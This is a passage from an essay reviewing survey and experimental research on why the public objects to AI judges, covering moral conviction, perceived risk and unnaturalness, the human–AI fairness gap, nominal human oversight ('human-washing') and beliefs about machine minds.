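The researchers read the answers as moral conviction because convictions, unlike practical preferences, do not depend on consequences. Someone who opposes a new road because of its cost will support it if the cost falls enough, but someone who opposes slavery will not change their mind on learning that it is efficient. If opponents of legal AI would also keep objecting whatever its benefits, they object on principle.

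The same answers have other possible explanations. People who distrust AI companies may say that proof would not change their minds because they don't expect to believe it. Respondents may also be concerned about a harm that "safe and beneficial" doesn't cover. For example, an illustrator whose pictures a company used without permission to train an image generator still has a complaint even if the generator is safe. And people may be bad at predicting what would change their minds. Some of the Americans who came to accept in vitro fertilisation in the 1970s would presumably have said beforehand that nothing could persuade them.

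Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered a plan for an experiment that could separate some of these readings. They would ask about 1,500 Americans to choose between human decision-makers and AI, half of them for judges and half for autonomous weapons. The AI would improve public safety by 1%, then 5%, and eventually 100%, with similar offers for equal treatment and cost. Anyone who refused every offer would count as a "never-switcher". To test whether participants meant what they said, the experiment would also let them give up part of a bonus to change a $100 donation to an organisation that opposes AI in that field. Separate questions about moral agency and human dignity would help show whether never-switchers care more about the machine's mind or the defendant's standing. The experiment was scheduled for May 2026, but no results appear to be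 public yet.

People who think a machine cannot understand a defendant might oppose AI judges even if the benefits were proven, but so might people who think only citizens may judge one another. So even if most opponents hold a moral conviction, we don't know whether it is about the machine's mind.

The objection may not be about judging either. Across the four uses of AI, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found a single underlying factor, meaning that people who moralised one use tended to moralise the others. A person who rejects both AI paintings and AI judges may have one general objection and no particular view about courts. People can still see some uses as worse than others, just as someone afraid of heights dislikes both ladders and cliffs more than other people do but finds cliffs worse. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Oldemburgo de Mello accepts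 that treating AI as wrong whatever the consequences could be reasonable, and asks whether it is.

### What people find wrong with an AI judge

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, studied what makes some uses of AI less acceptable than others. They asked 589 Americans to consider 12 uses each, from a set of 100. For each use, participants ticked whether it was risky, benefited someone, was dishonest, was unnatural or reduced accountability, then rated its acceptability from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. The table shows the results for some uses in law and medicine, including the share of participants who ticked each quality.

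| Use of AI | Acceptability | Risky | Benefits someone | Dishonest | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 20% | 39% | 50% | 62% |
| Robot surgery with no doctor present | 1.90 | 96% | 28% | 24% | 63% | 49% |
| Judging small claims and civil disputes | 2.64 | 68% | 26% | 25% | 50% | 67% |
| Serving as someone's main source of mental health support | 3.14 | 81% | 35% | 4% | 42% | 31% |
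| Issuing traffic tickets and minor penalties | 3.70 | 55% | 56% | 27% | 25% | 52% |

Lord Briggs guessed that people would accept a robot's ruling in a dispute over a kettle before they accepted one on somebody's liberty. Participants objected less to AI in small claims than in sentencing, but on average they still found its use in small claims unacceptable. The two uses differed mainly in how risky participants thought they were. Half the participants called each use unnatural.

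The five qualities explained 91.4% of the variation in acceptability between uses, while risk and benefit alone explained 69.6%. For uses by organisations, which include courts, unnaturalness had the greatest weight. We can use those weights for a rough version of the perfect-AI test. If nobody thought AI sentencing was risky, its predicted score would rise from 1.85 to about 3.3, still on the unacceptable side of neutral. If everybody also thought it benefited someone, the score would reach about 4.2, just past neutral. However, the weight for benefit is too imprecise to rely on.

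This calculation treats the qualities as causes, which they may not be. People who already dislike AI judges may tick every bad quality on the list. To allow for this, Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to the perceptions of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it. The qualities then explained 46.6% of the variation, much less but still substantial.

Perceived risk would disappear if people believed the AI was perfect. Concern about reduced accountability might not, because people could still have nobody to blame, but an AI that could answer for its rulings might satisfy them. The objection that AI is unnatural seems likely to remain even if the AI were perfect and conscious, since a conscious machine is no more natural than an unconscious one. It is also the hardest of the three objections to defend, because most people accept other unnatural things, such as anaesthetics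 in surgery. Participants who chose it may have had a better objection in mind, such as the loss of a relationship between two people, but they could not express that by choosing from the list.

### John Smith's day in robot court

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) compared human and AI judges more directly. In September 2020 they gave 1,710 Americans a story about John Smith, a 25-year-old who loses his case in every version. In one, an arbitrator refuses him a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens. In another, a court denies him bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he receives the maximum sentence of fifteen years for manslaughter after he robs a bank and waves a gun at a teller, who dies of a heart attack.

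Each participant read one story. The experimenters randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision-maker had weighed the factors. At an AI hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm, which also assessed his credibility and emotions. Participants then rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7.

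On average, participants rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human, a difference Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia call the human–AI fairness gap. In March 2021 they repeated the bail story with 5,086 people and found a gap of 0.58. This time, a hearing raised the rating by 0.29 and an understandable decision raised it by 0.30. Each helped the algorithm about as much as the human, so people did not think it pointless to address a machine.

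Together, the two improvements are almost exactly as large as the gap, so an algorithm that held a hearing and reached an understandable decision was rated about as highly as a human who did neither. But participants would still rate a human judge higher if the human also gave John a hearing and an understandable decision. The comparison between an AI that holds hearings and a human who doesn't matters most where courts are too busy to offer them and AI could, as in Florida's three-minute arraignments.

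The gap also did not clearly depend on what John stood to lose. It was somewhat larger for the sentence than for the refund, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. This seems to conflict with the finding that people consider AI sentencing much less acceptable than AI small claims, but the two studies asked different questions. Someone could think an algorithm makes both procedures less fair by the same amount, and still object more to AI sentencing because unfairness matters more when someone may go to prison.

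Fairness ratings also reflect more than whether a human or an algorithm decides. Participants rated the algorithm's fifteen-year sentence fairer (about 4.4) than the human arbitrator's refusal of a refund (about 3.6), so they did not think every human procedure fairer than every automated one. Perhaps they thought John deserved his money back, or disliked a retailer's contract that kept him out of court.

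### Why people thought the algorithm less fair

To explain the gap, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also asked participants how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel that he had a chance to make his case. Lower perceived accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap, lower perceived thoroughness for 27%, understanding for 12%, and the chance to make his case for 2%. Most of the gap they could explain was therefore about performance. The remaining 30% or so might include objections of principle, along with anything else they did not ask about.

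The estimates depend on the strong assumption that no general attitude affects both how accurate and how fair people think the algorithm is. The experimenters adjusted for trust in legal authorities, but not for dislike of machines. Someone who opposes robot judges on principle may also rate them as less accurate, so some objections of principle could look like objections to performance.

Participants thought the algorithm was less accurate than the human, even though the bail story described both in the same words, as able to predict John's behaviour "to a very high degree of accuracy". If people do not accept what experimenters tell them about performance, some of those who rejected Friis and Riley's superior AI may never have imagined an AI that was superior. Their objection might weaken if they saw AI decide cases well for several years.

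### A human who barely looks

Most courts that use AI keep a human judge, and people seem to find this reassuring. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, had 7,651 participants assess sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who read the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. Participants rated the third arrangement as fair as a human deciding alone, even when the human gave the recommendation only minimal scrutiny. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that people rated decisions by a human and an AI together much like decisions by a human alone.

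Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a court makes a flawed algorithm look respectable by having a person nominally oversee it. For Susienka, the Quebec court and the EU's Court of Justice, it matters whether the human really makes the decision, but the participants' ratings hardly depended on how closely the human had looked.

They may have assumed that any judge who reads a recommendation will catch a serious mistake, a belief about performance that may be false. Or they may have wanted a person to sign the decision so that somebody would be answerable if it was wrong. If that is all people want, a judge's signature is enough, but the judge would be taking responsibility for a decision she had not examined.

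The human reviewer reassured some groups more than others. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. This may be because people who trust human judges less are less reassured by adding one, though the experiment did not establish this. Courts that relied on the average result would overlook people whom the reviewer had not fully reassured.

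### Do people object because machines have no minds?

In "People are averse to machines making moral decisions" (2018), the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found across nine studies that people did not want machines to make moral decisions in driving, law, medicine or war. The aversion was related to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel, and it persisted even when the machine's decision turned out well.

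That last result suggests that people object in principle, but it isn't conclusive, because one decision that turned out well doesn't show that a machine is reliable. A participant could be pleased with the outcome and still expect a mindless machine to do badly next time.

This possibility also helps reconcile Bigman and Gray with Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, who found that beliefs about understanding explained little of the fairness gap. People may think that a judge without a mind will overlook things and get cases wrong. They would then rate it lower for thoroughness and accuracy because they believe it cannot think, and their objection would be about performance.

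Berkeley Dietvorst and Daniel Bartels proposed a different explanation in 2022. They argued that people expect algorithms to choose whatever produces the best total result, and object to them making moral decisions because they think other considerations should count too. Someone might fear, for instance, that an AI would keep a harmless prisoner in jail to deter others. Developers could answer this fear by building an AI that did not reason that way, without having to give it a mind.

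Bigman and Gray also tried to reduce the aversion by limiting the machine to advising a human, making it seem more expert, and, in the study closest to the second test, making it seem more able to feel. Some of these changes helped, but the aversion was hard to eliminate. The remaining aversion is difficult to interpret, because participants might have objected to any machine, even one with feelings, or might not have believed that the machine had feelings.

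Other surveys suggest that people might object to an AI judge even if it had a mind. Participants in the study by Eriksson and colleagues rated an organisation's decision to shut down an AI that claimed to be conscious and asked to go on existing as acceptable, at 5.24 out of 7, though they may not have believed the claim. The same paper cites a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, in which 71% of Americans agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect but 85% wanted AIs to remain subservient to humans. A judge gives orders to the people in court, so anyone who wants AI to stay subservient has a reason to reject even a conscious AI judge.

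Bigman and Gray's participants answered before most people had talked to a language model. In a 2024 study, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans about ChatGPT, and about two-thirds thought it might have some degree of experience. People who used it more often were more likely to think so. If seeing machines as mindless causes the aversion, regular users should object less to AI judges. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI were more accepting of it, although people who like AI also choose to use it more.

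In another 2024 study, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues showed 299 American adults pairs of short explanations of why an act was right or wrong, one written by a human and one by GPT-4, without saying which was which. Participants rated GPT-4's explanations as better on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. The study resembles Volokh's contest, and it suggests that people who object to an AI making moral decisions are not objecting to the quality of what it writes. However, people may approve of an anonymous explanation without being willing to let its author send somebody to prison.

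A better experiment would tell all participants that an AI judge had decided thousands of cases at least as well as the best human judges. It would also tell half of them that, according to scientists, the AI was conscious, understood its cases and could be held responsible. If the two groups objected equally, their objection would not depend on the machine's mind. Getting participants to believe the description would be difficult, so the experimenters would have to ask afterwards whether they had believed it and compare only those who had.

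### What surveys can tell us about whether the objection is right

When an objection depends on a factual belief, researchers can check the belief. If people oppose AI judges because they think AI is less accurate, and courts find that it is more accurate, their reason for objecting no longer holds. The experiments suggest that this already applies to many people, or will. Philosophers who reject even a perfect AI judge should therefore be careful about claiming that the public agrees with them, because some people would accept a better AI judge.

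We cannot use a survey to check an objection of principle in this way. In 1958 only 4% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and White people, and the size of the majority did not justify its view. An unattractive cause does not refute an objection either, since someone may have learned to distrust machines from films and still be right that a defendant is owed a human judge. We have to examine the arguments to find out whether the objection is right.

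Public opinion can matter even if it is wrong. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia point out that people obey the law partly because they think it is fair, so they may be less likely to follow the rulings of a court that seems unfair. But the participants in their study only read about John Smith, and none of them lost a case or had to decide whether to obey a ruling. Lord Sumption's prediction that people will be slower to accept a machine's ruling therefore remains largely untested. A study by Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan provides some evidence against it. According to the summary by the Max Planck Institute for Innovation & Competition (2022), people may prefer an algorithm even for moral decisions, provided it applies principles of fairness consistently.

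If the public should decide whether to replace judges, as Lord Briggs says, a majority may keep human judges without first proving that its objection is right. But the majority's dislike of AI judges is a much weaker reason for refusing one when both people in a dispute want it.
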